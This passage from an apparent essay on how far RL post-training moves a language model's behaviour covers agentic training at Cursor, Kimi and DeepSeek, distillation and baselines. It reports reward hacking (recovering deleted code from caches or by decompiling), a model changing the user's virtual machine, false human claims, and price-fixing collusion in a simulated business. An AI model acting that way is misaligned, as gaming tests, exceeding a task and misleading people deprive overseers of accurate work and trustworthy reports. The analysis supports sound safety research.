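The size of the change can be almost unrelated to RL compute. If a policy fails every attempt at every problem, GRPO without a KL penalty never updates it, no matter how much compute the run uses. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, clearly changed a model's performance with a short run that trained 26 bytes of parameters.

A developer who reports RL's share of compute could also report the number of episodes and how often they succeeded, which would show how much information the rewards could have provided. Measuring how far the policy moved, by comparing it with a saved copy of the starting model, would take little compute. For the run of ten million 10,000-token episodes, generating 10,000 new responses of the same length and running them through the starting model would take about 0.05% as many operations as the run itself.

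The comparison should include prompts unlike those in training, and results for individual prompts as well as the average. Repeating it throughout the run would produce a curve of distance against compute. Comparing this with ScaleRL's curve of pass rate would show whether the policy keeps changing after its pass rate levels off.

Distance alone doesn't show what changed, because a policy that only rewords its answers can be many nats from where it started. At the same points in the run, developers would also need to test particular behaviours, such as how often the model cheats when a test is easy to game.

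## What do agentic environments teach that pretraining text does not?

Agentic environments mostly train a model to combine skills that people have written about at length, such as reading error logs, delegating work and leaving notes for a colleague. Pretraining text rarely contains complete episodes in which one author takes hundreds of actions, reads the result of each, and continues after losing most of the record of earlier steps. Premise 4 of the small-update argument, that RL only makes existing behaviour more frequent, is therefore more accurate for individual steps than for complete episodes.

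In an agentic environment, the policy uses tools over many turns and receives the results of its actions, whereas it usually answers a mathematics problem in a single uninterrupted response.

### One episode, turn by turn

Suppose an online shop rejects customers born on 29 February, and a user asks for a fix. The policy can search the shop's code, open and edit files, and run programs. One attempt might go like this.

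| Turn | The policy writes | Tokens | The environment returns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search for "birth date" | 60 | Matching lines | 300 |
| 2 | A command to open the validation file | 40 | The file | 2,000 |
| 3 | A call to a tool that doesn't exist | 50 | "Tool not found" | 20 |
| 4 | An edit to the leap-year rule | 200 | Confirmation | 20 |
| 5 | A command to run the shop's tests | 40 | One failure, with a log | 600 |
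| 6 | A second edit and a message to the user | 260 | Nothing further | 0 |

The training system then runs tests that the policy hasn't seen. They pass, so the reward is 1.

The policy wrote only 650 of these 3,590 tokens, and the update trains it only on those. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a convenient notation, with x for the request, aᵢ for the policy's action on turn i and yᵢ for the environment's response. If E stands for the environment's own probabilities, the log-probability of the whole episode is

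Σ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁) + Σ log E(yᵢ | everything before it)

Training can't change E, so the second sum drops out of the gradient. In its simplest form, the update follows

A × Σ ∇ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where A is the attempt's reward minus the average for its group. The 2,000 tokens of the opened file appear only to the right of the bar. They affect what the policy does next, but the update doesn't train the policy to write them.

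With two passes in eight attempts, as in the multiplication example, A is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. GRPO, as described in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, gives every token in an attempt the same A, so the call to the missing tool gets +0.75, the same as the edit that fixed the bug.

Comparing attempts corrects some of this. If four of the six failures and one of the two passes contain the bad call, the call's total is 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 (ignoring differences in length), so it becomes less likely. If three failures and one pass contain it, the total is zero. A harmless mistake is about as common in passes as in failures, so the final reward does little to remove it.

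The policy's actions also partly determine its input. In pretraining, developers pick the documents, but in the example, the log on turn 5 exists only because of the edit on turn 4. As training changes the policy, its input includes different files, errors and half-finished programs. By the hundredth turn, most of that input may be the policy's own work and its results, and no pretraining document contains that exact history.

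### Training inside the product

Cursor trained its Composer 2 model, described in March 2026, in close copies of its customers' coding sessions. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, is the same one the product uses. The model can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code and the web. Besides the user's request, the prompt contains details of recent files and the user's earlier messages.

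Each session runs in its own virtual machine, which can hold a complete development environment with a browser. Cursor's system can start more than 500 of these machines per second on each cluster. A separate copy of the product's server software handles functions such as searching code by meaning, and a proxy controls internet access. Cursor deliberately departs from the product in places, such as by checking the details of tool calls more strictly and sometimes removing a tool.

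The reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice. Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalises habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. There is also a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points. After 99 units, it takes another 21 to cost 2 more. Wasted effort is therefore expensive on an easy task and cheap on a long one. The policy learned to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns.

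RL also produced habits that Cursor didn't want. At times the model left long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Both habits have human precedents, since programmers write long comments and some prefer the terminal, but people seldom use comments to work out their next edit. Cursor watches for such habits during training and sometimes adds a reward to counter them.

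Cursor trains asynchronously, with some machines generating episodes while others update the model. A generating machine can load new parameters mid-episode, so an earlier version of the policy may write the first turns and a later version the last. This keeps the later tokens closer to the current policy. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so its model can't make the gradual progress on repeated problems that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw in their text games.

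Composer 2 also keeps a KL term. Cursor estimates it with k1 because the alternative, k3, becomes very noisy when the two distributions are far apart. Cursor's description of the algorithm doesn't include a coefficient, so we can't tell how strongly the term constrains the policy. After each step, Cursor sends only the weight changes to the machines that generate episodes. For a model of about a trillion parameters, these changes compress to a few gigabytes because each update is small.

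### Marking an error where it occurs

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct particular turns. In an episode with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that isn't available hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and calculates how the model's next-token probabilities change.

The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher, π(· | h, c), is conditioned on the history h before the faulty turn and the hint c, while the student, π(· | h), is conditioned only on the history. An extra loss, based on the KL divergence between them, moves the student towards the teacher on that turn only. Suppose the model chooses the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 1% of the time with it. Training moves the 30% towards 1%, so the model should depend less on the hint afterwards. The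 ordinary reward for the whole episode still applies.

This loss pulls the policy towards a deliberately altered version of itself, which a KL penalty does not do. It also supplies a target for every token in the turn, far more information than a single score at the end.

The method fits premise 4 well. The teacher is the same model given a hint, so it can demonstrate only what the model can already do with that hint. But the hint can contain information the model lacked, such as a company's unusual naming convention, and training can then make the model follow the convention without the hint. Cursor used the method for tool errors, coding style and communication, which are the kinds of local habit that a final test hardly measures.

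### Summarising its own past

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long coding tasks exceed that limit. Many harnesses therefore replace the earlier history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, but this can remove information the model needs.

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor made compaction part of RL. When the history reaches a fixed length, the system prompts the model to summarise it. The model can first think about what to keep. It then continues from the summary and a few other details, such as its plan and the remaining tasks. On hard problems this happens several times in one episode.

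The final reward applies to every token the model wrote in the chain, including the summaries, so the model can learn to summarize well without anyone writing example summaries. Suppose the model learns on turn 30 that a library uses unusual system-call numbers. If it leaves this out of its summary, it may waste the next 50 turns and fail, and training then makes that summary less likely.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained method with a carefully tuned prompt, thousands of tokens long, that had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. The tuned prompt produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens on average. The trained method used little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. The trained method halved the errors that compaction caused on Cursor's own benchmark, with limits of both 40,000 and 80,000 tokens.

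In one of their examples of the trained behaviour, an early version of Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a supplied virtual machine that imitates an unusual processor. It solved the task in 170 turns, and at one point condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. The summary included the goal, the work so far, the errors and their fixes, and the file locations. It also included the fact that no picture of the game had appeared yet, and the work remaining "for the next assistant".

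That reads like a handover note between engineers, which is a familiar kind of document, though few people have had to write one because they were about to forget the last two hours. RL seems to have taught the model which details matter for its own later work without changing the kind of document it writes.

Other developers train compaction too. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that its method raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, by 7.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and by 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger model, then used the method in its RL.

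A model's score can also improve without the model learning any of this. DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded its 128,000-token limit on more than 20% of the questions in a web-search test. Software that managed the context from outside the model raised its score from 51.4 to 67.6. The software provided the new behaviour, so the model's dispositions needn't have changed.

### Directing copies of itself

Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor built on, learned through RL to divide a task among other agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that can create sub-agents and give each a part of the task. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the policy, and training updates only the orchestrator. It treats the sub-agents' results as output from the environment, like the yᵢ in the earlier formula.

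The developers froze the sub-agents because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did well. With the sub-agents fixed, the reward is used only to train how the orchestrator divides and combines the work.

Left to the task reward alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, a failure the report calls serial collapse. The reward therefore has extra terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

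The first term rewards creating sub-agents, the middle term rewards sub-agents for finishing their assignments, and the last rewards the result. The middle term is included because a policy rewarded for creating sub-agents can create many without dividing the task usefully. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the result is rewarded.

They also limit an episode by its critical steps, not its total steps. For each stage, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

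critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a task requires reading 20 sources at 10 steps each. A single agent needs 200 steps. An orchestrator can instead create 20 sub-agents in one step, wait 10 steps for the slowest to finish, and combine the results in one more, for a total of 12 critical steps. Creating another 20 sub-agents to read the same sources wouldn't reduce that number.

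The training prompts set tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, but never told the model to work in parallel. Parallel work increased over the run along with accuracy. On broad searches, the swarm of agents was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct items it found with the share of its items that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

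Kimi's announcement gives K2.5 a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) quotes company figures of 300 and 4,000 for the later K2.6, but treats them as a product description, not as evidence about training. K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer has publicly said it trained the orchestrator with RL.

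Training a model to delegate doesn't necessarily make it better at delegating than other models. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. SwarmBench prompted various models to act as orchestrator, and all of them could do it to some degree. We don't know which models besides Kimi K2.5 had practised the role in training, so this result doesn't show that language models can do it without such practice.

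### Made-up tasks and their loopholes

RL needs a lot of tasks, and developers now use models to generate many of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Model-written |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| Calculation with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
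| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Model-written |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek matched bug reports on GitHub with the changes that fixed them. An agent then rebuilt each project so that its tests would run. DeepSeek kept a project only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

The 4,417 general tasks come from 1,827 environments that a model built from scratch. For a category such as travel planning, an agent collects data, stores it in a database and writes tools for looking things up. It then writes a task, along with one program that solves the task using only those tools and another that checks the answer. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and repeats the process.

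In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines the limits on that day's other spending. Finding a plan that works takes a lot of effort, but checking one is easy. On a sample of 50 general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time, and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time.

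Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. To create some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a program and leaves the rest working. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and it succeeds if the program's original tests pass.

In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring agents and calls them reward hacking.

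Human text describes all of these techniques. Programmers write tutorials on decompiling, and someone who had lost the source code of a real product would welcome an assistant that could recover it this way. Decompiling counts as gaming here because the task's designers wanted the model to write the feature again. The tests reward both solutions equally, so the model may have had no reason to distinguish this task from a real request to recover lost code.

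The line can also be hard to draw in ordinary work. In the *Doom* task, the model reported in its summary that it had changed the memory system of the virtual machine the user had supplied to run the game. That may have been sensible debugging, since the machine kept running out of memory, but it also altered the program the finished work had to run on.

Pretraining text includes plenty about cheating in exams and breaking software, so exploiting a flawed task isn't a new kind of behavior. It contains fewer long records of someone searching one artificial task after another for exploitable leftovers and being rewarded for each success. RL can turn this search from an occasional idea into something a model does routinely.

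### Familiar steps in unfamiliar sequences

Debugging from logs is the clearest case of a task already familiar from pretraining text. One problem in Cursor's benchmark begins with a short complaint that a job reports failure even after a retry succeeds. The model has to compare the code with server logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and discover that a build tool has translated one line wrongly. Programmers have described many investigations of this kind. An environment also lets the model act on each guess and see what happens, but the reasoning is similar to what programmers have already written down.

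DeepSeek's preparation for RL is good evidence that models can combine familiar skills when prompted. The company had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, and it wrote prompts asking the model to do both together. The model managed this only occasionally and not very robustly, but that gave RL some successes to reinforce.

DeepSeek also kept a general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance of passing that filter. The final set therefore contains mostly tasks the model could already solve at least occasionally, as we would expect from premise 4. However, the model had already had a good deal of training, so this doesn't show what the base model could do.

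Cursor, however, argues that RL did more than reweight a fixed set of solutions in Composer 2, because both the average score and the best score among several attempts at each task rose during RL. But this evidence is as ambiguous as a rise in pass@k, since RL may only have made existing solutions easier to find.

Long episodes make the disagreement partly a matter of scale. Suppose a task takes 200 turns, and on each turn the starting model does the right thing 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds with probability

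0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about once in 28,500 attempts. If RL raises the figure for each turn to 99.9%, the success rate becomes 82%. Nothing the model does on any turn is new, and the KL divergence is only about 0.05 nats per turn, or 9.3 over the episode. Yet a researcher who sampled a thousand complete attempts from the starting model would probably see no successes and might conclude that it couldn't do the task.

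Real mistakes are usually less final than this, because an agent can notice an error and undo it. Recovering from errors is probably one of the main things these environments teach. People often leave it out of published work, since they tend to post only the program that worked. Forum threads and bug trackers preserve some failures, but seldom every command and its output.

The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. If a model looks for a shortcut on one turn in a thousand, it does so at least once in 18% of 200-turn episodes. A test with single-turn prompts would nearly always miss this habit.

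### Could a human-like character still do the work?

Marks and colleagues expect models to keep relying on human-like characters, partly because these make the training objective easy to fit. They are uncertain whether this will last. They worry about the scale of post-training, and they think characters could plausibly fit less well in "extremely novel settings". Their examples are taking in data that people have no sense for, such as industrial sensor readings or genomic data, and directly controlling equipment in hundreds of separate factories.

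By that standard, most of these environments are ordinary. A skilled programmer could do Composer's tasks, and a patient travel agent could plan the trip from Hangzhou. The model still works through text in a conversation that a user began. Composer even adapted to having its memory cut off by writing the kind of note a person would leave for a colleague.

Marks and colleagues also mention cases in which models carry human details into agentic work, where they make no sense. OpenAI's o3, a model that went through extensive RL, has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices when instructed to maximise profit, which is a familiar kind of human business misconduct. These incidents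 show that long practice with tools hadn't removed the influence of human text, though they don't show that a human-like character accounts for everything the models did.

The persona account fits less well where the model's situation differs from any person's. Marks and colleagues list some traits that rarely appear in fiction, including being able to coordinate with many copies of oneself and being at ease without a lasting memory. K2.5's orchestrator needs something like the first trait, and Composer needs something like the second. The way a human manager divides up a report is a reasonable guide to how an orchestrator will do it, but managers can't create a hundred identical workers in one step and dismiss them when the slowest finishes. If a policy becomes very good at exploiting that ability, knowing how human managers work will be less and less help in predicting what it does.

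A reward can also be unfamiliar in a familiar setting. K2.5 was rewarded for creating sub-agents, so it created extra ones, which its developers had to discourage. We could have predicted this from the reward, without imagining a character. The persona theory is least useful in cases like this, even though we can always find a character that fits afterwards, such as a manager who hires more staff than the department needs.

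Non-human examples are becoming more common in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that this text now includes information about earlier AI systems, and that this appears to influence current ones. Future base models may well be trained on many transcripts of agents summarising their work and directing copies of themselves. These behaviours would then no longer be rare in pretraining text, which would make premise 4 easier to defend, but the dispositions that carried over would be less human than assumed in the small-update argument.

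Published scores don't show how much of this behaviour exists before agent training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's benchmark and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, but Moonshot had already trained K2.5 as an agent before releasing it. Cassano and Rush compared two ways of summarising, and SwarmBench compared finished models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) addresses the earlier stage, where a direct test of premise 4 would have to begin.

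Such a test could give a base model and its agent-trained successor the same unfinished episodes and compare what they do next. One episode might have reached the context limit, and another might include an accessible leftover cache. Researchers could then add a short prompt describing the behaviour, much as Cursor's hints do. If the base model writes a useful summary once asked, it already had the skill, and RL trained it to use that skill without being asked. For the cache, it would be more informative to measure how often each model searches for it without being prompted.

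## Which model should the change be measured from?

To compare a base model with its agent-trained successor, we have to decide which model is the base, and recent pipelines include several candidates. Premise 5 of the small-update argument is that RL starts from a known base model. In many of the large recipes, RL starts from a model that developers have already taught to reason, often with text from another model that has been through RL. The finished model can be very close to that starting point but far from the pretrained model that the argument is about.

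### How DeepSeek made R1

R1-Zero is the simplest case because DeepSeek trained it by RL directly from V3-Base, the pretrained model, so any difference between the two comes from RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. R1-Zero's output was also hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

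DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

1. In the cold start, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of long reasoning traces before any RL. The traces came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept readable ones that reached the right answer, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used these as examples for a language model that rewrote more. The resulting model was Dev1.
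2. Reasoning RL trained Dev1 with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
3. DeepSeek then sampled several responses per problem from the RL-trained model and kept the correct, readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set to get Dev3.
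4. A final 1,700 steps of RL, on reasoning and later also on human preferences, turned Dev3 into R1.

(Lambert puts the cold-start data at over 100,000 samples, but DeepSeek itself describes collecting thousands.)

The table shows which parameters each model started from. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge language model prefers the tested model's answers to another model's.

| Model | Starting parameters | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
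|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Cold start | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reasoning RL | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 | Final RL | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Dev3 starts from V3-Base again, not from Dev2. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes this round of fine-tuning as a continuation from the RL checkpoint, but DeepSeek's list of settings names V3-Base as the starting model for both rounds. R1's parameters therefore include only the RL updates from the last 1,700 steps. Whatever R1 gained from R1-Zero and Dev2 came through training text, although R1-Zero alone took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. Tang and colleagues passed on Ring-Zero's first RL stage in the same way, by fine-tuning the original base model on the trained policy's responses.

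The final RL stage alone added 1.7 points on AIME, while the whole pipeline added 64 points to the 15.6% that V3-Base scored at the start of R1-Zero's training. But the final stage also raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points.

Which stages count as RL is also debatable. Song and colleagues show that an RL update with 0/1 rewards can be written as next-token training on the policy's own correct responses. DeepSeek did much the same thing when it filtered its samples and fine-tuned V3-Base on the correct ones, except that one model wrote the responses and another learned from them. Counting only the stages that DeepSeek calls RL leaves this one out, even though most of the data V3-Base learned from was selected for correctness.

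The cold start also affects how human R1 seems. DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person because users find it more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering, and that it may lead users to trust R1 more than they should. A human-sounding chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that pretrained dispositions survived RL, because the developer may have added the human voice later.

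### The same change from two starting points

Suppose a pretrained model writes a long, self-checking trace once in 10,000 responses. After a cold start, it does so 90% of the time, and after RL 99% of the time. For a yes/no feature like this, if the finished model shows it with probability p and the baseline with probability q, the KL divergence is

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

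Measured from the cold-start model, the finished model has moved

0.99 × log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.07 nats

and measured from the pretrained model, it has moved

0.99 × log(0.99/0.0001) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.9999) ≈ 9.1 nats

A developer could truthfully report that RL moved the model by 0.07 nats on this feature, although the whole pipeline moved it by 9.1 nats. Both distances are at least as large when measured over complete responses, because sorting responses into two groups can't increase the distance between models.

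The distances also aren't additive. The cold-start model is 8.0 nats from the pretrained model. The RL stage measures only 0.07 nats from the cold-start model, but it increased the distance from the pretrained model by about 1.1 nats. This is because RL gave another 9% of responses a form that the pretrained model almost never produced, and KL divergence from the pretrained model weights each of those responses heavily.

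The starting point also determines how much a KL penalty restrains the policy. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty on the finished model would be 0.007 points of reward if measured from the cold-start model and 0.91 points if measured from the pretrained model, which is nearly the reward for a correct answer. Developers normally use the model at the start of the RL stage as the reference, so the penalty helps preserve whatever the cold start changed. Resetting the reference moves the starting point again.

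Even a distance of 9.1 nats doesn't show that the model has learned anything new, because the pretrained model already wrote such traces once in 10,000 responses.

### Distillation: RL's results without RL

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The simplest way is to fine-tune the student on responses the teacher wrote. DeepSeek did this with its 800,000 samples and six smaller Qwen and Llama models, without any RL. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by RL.

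The distilled model had no RL training, so RL moved it by exactly zero nats. It still reasons at length as R1 does, because it learned to imitate text that RL rewards had shaped. ProRL started from the smallest of the six distilled models, so even its original reference model had been trained to imitate an RL-trained model.

A student that learns only from its teacher's text has a weakness. When people use it, it continues from its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would not have made. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher assesses every token. If s is the student, T the teacher and h everything before the current token, training minimises

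Σ KL(s(· | h) ‖ T(· | h))

along the student's own responses. Suppose the student is working out 347 × 28 and has just made a carrying error. It gives "So" a 60% chance of coming next and "Wait" 1%, while the teacher gives "So" 10% and "Wait" 30%. Training makes "So" less likely and "Wait" more likely. The student learns to stop and check at such points, although nobody has marked its answer.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses both kinds of distillation. The largest models go through a cold start, RL on mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on a mix of responses with and without long reasoning, and then RL on a broader range of tasks. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models get their reasoning from the largest ones through fine-tuning and on-policy distillation. The Qwen team found that distillation from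 a strong teacher worked better than RL and was more efficient.

Several reports from 2026 use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models, like those DeepSeek trained for V3.2, into one student. KAT-Coder-V2.5 has five specialists and Solar Open 2 has twelve. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that older ways of combining specialists, such as averaging their parameters, often improve one area while making another worse.

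*Motif 3* (2026) has seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO. Its student starts as an ordinary fine-tuned model and writes one response to each prompt, which the specialist for the prompt's subject assesses. The developers switch off the scoring of answers and leave out the KL penalty towards a reference model, so this stage has no reward and nothing in its loss ties the student to its starting point. The student can still acquire what the specialists learned from their rewards.

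The loss has the same form as a KL penalty, but with the teacher in place of the reference model, so it pulls the student towards a model that may be far away. As shown earlier, maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same as minimising the policy's KL divergence from the best possible policy, t. If the teacher has reached t, training the student to match the teacher maximises the teacher's RL objective, even though the student never receives a reward.

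Real teachers don't fully reach t, so the student copies whatever they learned, including habits that their rewards reinforced by mistake. If a programming specialist has learned to store the expected outputs of tests, the student could learn this from the specialist's token probabilities, and the student's own training record would contain no suspicious rewards to investigate.

Premise 3, that rewards carry little information, doesn't imply that the student changes little, because the teacher gives it much more information than a reward does. In *Motif 3*, the teacher provides a number for every token, and in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, it provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. RL may have taught the specialists slowly, one reward at a time, but the student can learn the same things much faster.

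Distillation can also include an anchor. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with an earlier checkpoint of the student as an additional teacher for areas that no specialist covered. This works rather like a KL penalty on those areas, but it anchors the student to a model already in post-training, not to a plain text predictor. *Branch and Consolidate* does the same with a student that starts as a merger of several models' parameters, so its anchor is a merged model that no single training run produced.

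### Base models that already reason

A recent base model may already have been trained on a lot of reasoning before the cold start, partly through mid-training on selected data. The Qwen team trained Qwen3 on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and finally on long documents. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of tokens of the training text, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers.

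R1's 800,000 samples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. Qwen3's 5-trillion-token stage was over a thousand times larger, though only some of its data was reasoning. The Qwen team counts this stage as pretraining, and the base models it evaluates have completed it. Other developers would call it mid-training. "Distance from the base model" can therefore cover quite different amounts of training at different companies. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* even uses "base model" for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already trained as an agent.

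Wang and colleagues have the best evidence on what mid-training contributes. To explain why Olmo-3-7B reasons better when it opens with "Okay", they compared the model's internal states during writing to the states that different training documents produce. The most effective openings made the model's states more similar to those produced by the reasoning traces in its mid-training data. No pretraining source showed a notable increase in similarity.

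In another test, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training data and repeated the training. When given the instruction "Think duck duck goose", the new model scored 17% on MATH-500, compared with 6% for the model trained on the unedited data. Much of what looks like a base model's response to instructions may come from mid-training.

Their edited models also show how wording can distort a measurement of distance. After they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data, the model's chance of choosing "Okay" at the relevant point fell from 15% to about one in two million. A later model that always chose "Okay" there would be 1.9 nats from the unedited model and 14.5 nats from the edited one, even though the edited model still reasoned well when someone supplied "Okay".

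Some of the assistant's refusal behavior is also present by this point. When a response opened with an apology, the mid-trained Olmo model tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. With the reasoning opening, it refused more selectively, closer to the post-trained versions of Olmo. Later training would therefore appear to change refusals less if measured from this model than from one trained only on raw web text.

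AI-written text also gets into pretraining data unintentionally. DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. So even R1-Zero, which was trained from V3-Base and is the cleanest case of RL from a base model, didn't start from a model trained only on human text. V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, before any reasoning model was publicly released. Web text from 2026 presumably contains far more AI output, including reasoning traces.

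Future training may have no clear boundary to measure from. Song and colleagues propose training on all kinds of data with one objective. In their main test, they mixed mid-training data into the last part of pretraining and kept it in the mix during RL. On reasoning puzzles, a model with 124 million parameters reached higher accuracy this way than with separate stages and the same total compute. A developer using this method could measure from a checkpoint saved just before the first RL response. But the later changes would come from ordinary text as well as rewards, so their total wouldn't measure the effect of RL alone.

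### Which baseline the argument needs

The table adds two more invented probabilities to the earlier example. A mid-trained model writes long, self-checking traces 20% of the time and the company's previous release does so 97% of the time, compared with 99% for the finished model.

| Baseline | Probability of a long trace | KL of the finished model, in nats | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
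| Raw pretrained model | 0.01% | 9.1 | All training after general text |
| Mid-trained model | 20% | 1.5 | Post-training |
| Cold-start checkpoint | 90% | 0.07 | RL alone |
| Previous release | 97% | 0.009 | What users will notice when they upgrade |

The right baseline for measuring the effect of RL is the cold-start checkpoint from the start of the run, not a reference model from a later reset. The previous release is more useful for someone deciding whether to repeat old safety tests, but the new model may not descend from it. For example, DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, rather than training R1 from V3. R1 scores 80% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for V3, and slightly lower than V3 on a test of following instructions. Those differences matter to users, but they don't come from any single stage of training.

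The conclusion of the small-update argument is about dispositions that come from human text, so the change must be measured from the raw pretrained model and include every later training stage. If fine-tuning on another model's reasoning has already replaced a disposition, the fact that RL then leaves the replacement unchanged doesn't support the argument. Evidence that RL alone barely moves a model, such as a small KL from a fine-tuned checkpoint, supports a narrower claim than the argument's conclusion.

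A defender could accept the narrower claim and still find it useful. If RL moves a model very little from its cold-start checkpoint, researchers can study that checkpoint and expect much of what they find to apply to the finished system. But they would have to repeat this for each new pipeline, and they couldn't assume that the dispositions they found were human ones. Some would come from the developer's choice of examples, and others from the rewards used to train whichever model wrote those examples.

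Measuring from the raw pretrained model also has practical problems. That model assigns low probability to chat formatting. If it would use a particular formatting pattern in one of a million responses, and the finished model always uses it, that pattern alone adds 13.8 nats to the measured change. It is better to give each model a prompt that suits it, such as a written-out dialogue for the pretrained model, and count particular behaviours instead of comparing tokens.

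The result may also depend on whether reasoning is switched on. Users can switch off long reasoning in Qwen3, and the software then inserts an empty reasoning section so the model answers directly. If a model in this mode wrote long traces only 1% of the time, it would be 0.04 nats from the pretrained model in the example, measured only by how often each writes long traces. With reasoning switched on, the same parameters would be 9.1 nats away.

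### Which checkpoints are public

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closest to allowing every comparison in the table. The institute released its training data, its recipe, and checkpoints from several stages. So Wang and colleagues could restart training from a point before mid-training, and could compare the mid-trained model with one that had gone straight to RL and with fine-tuned versions.

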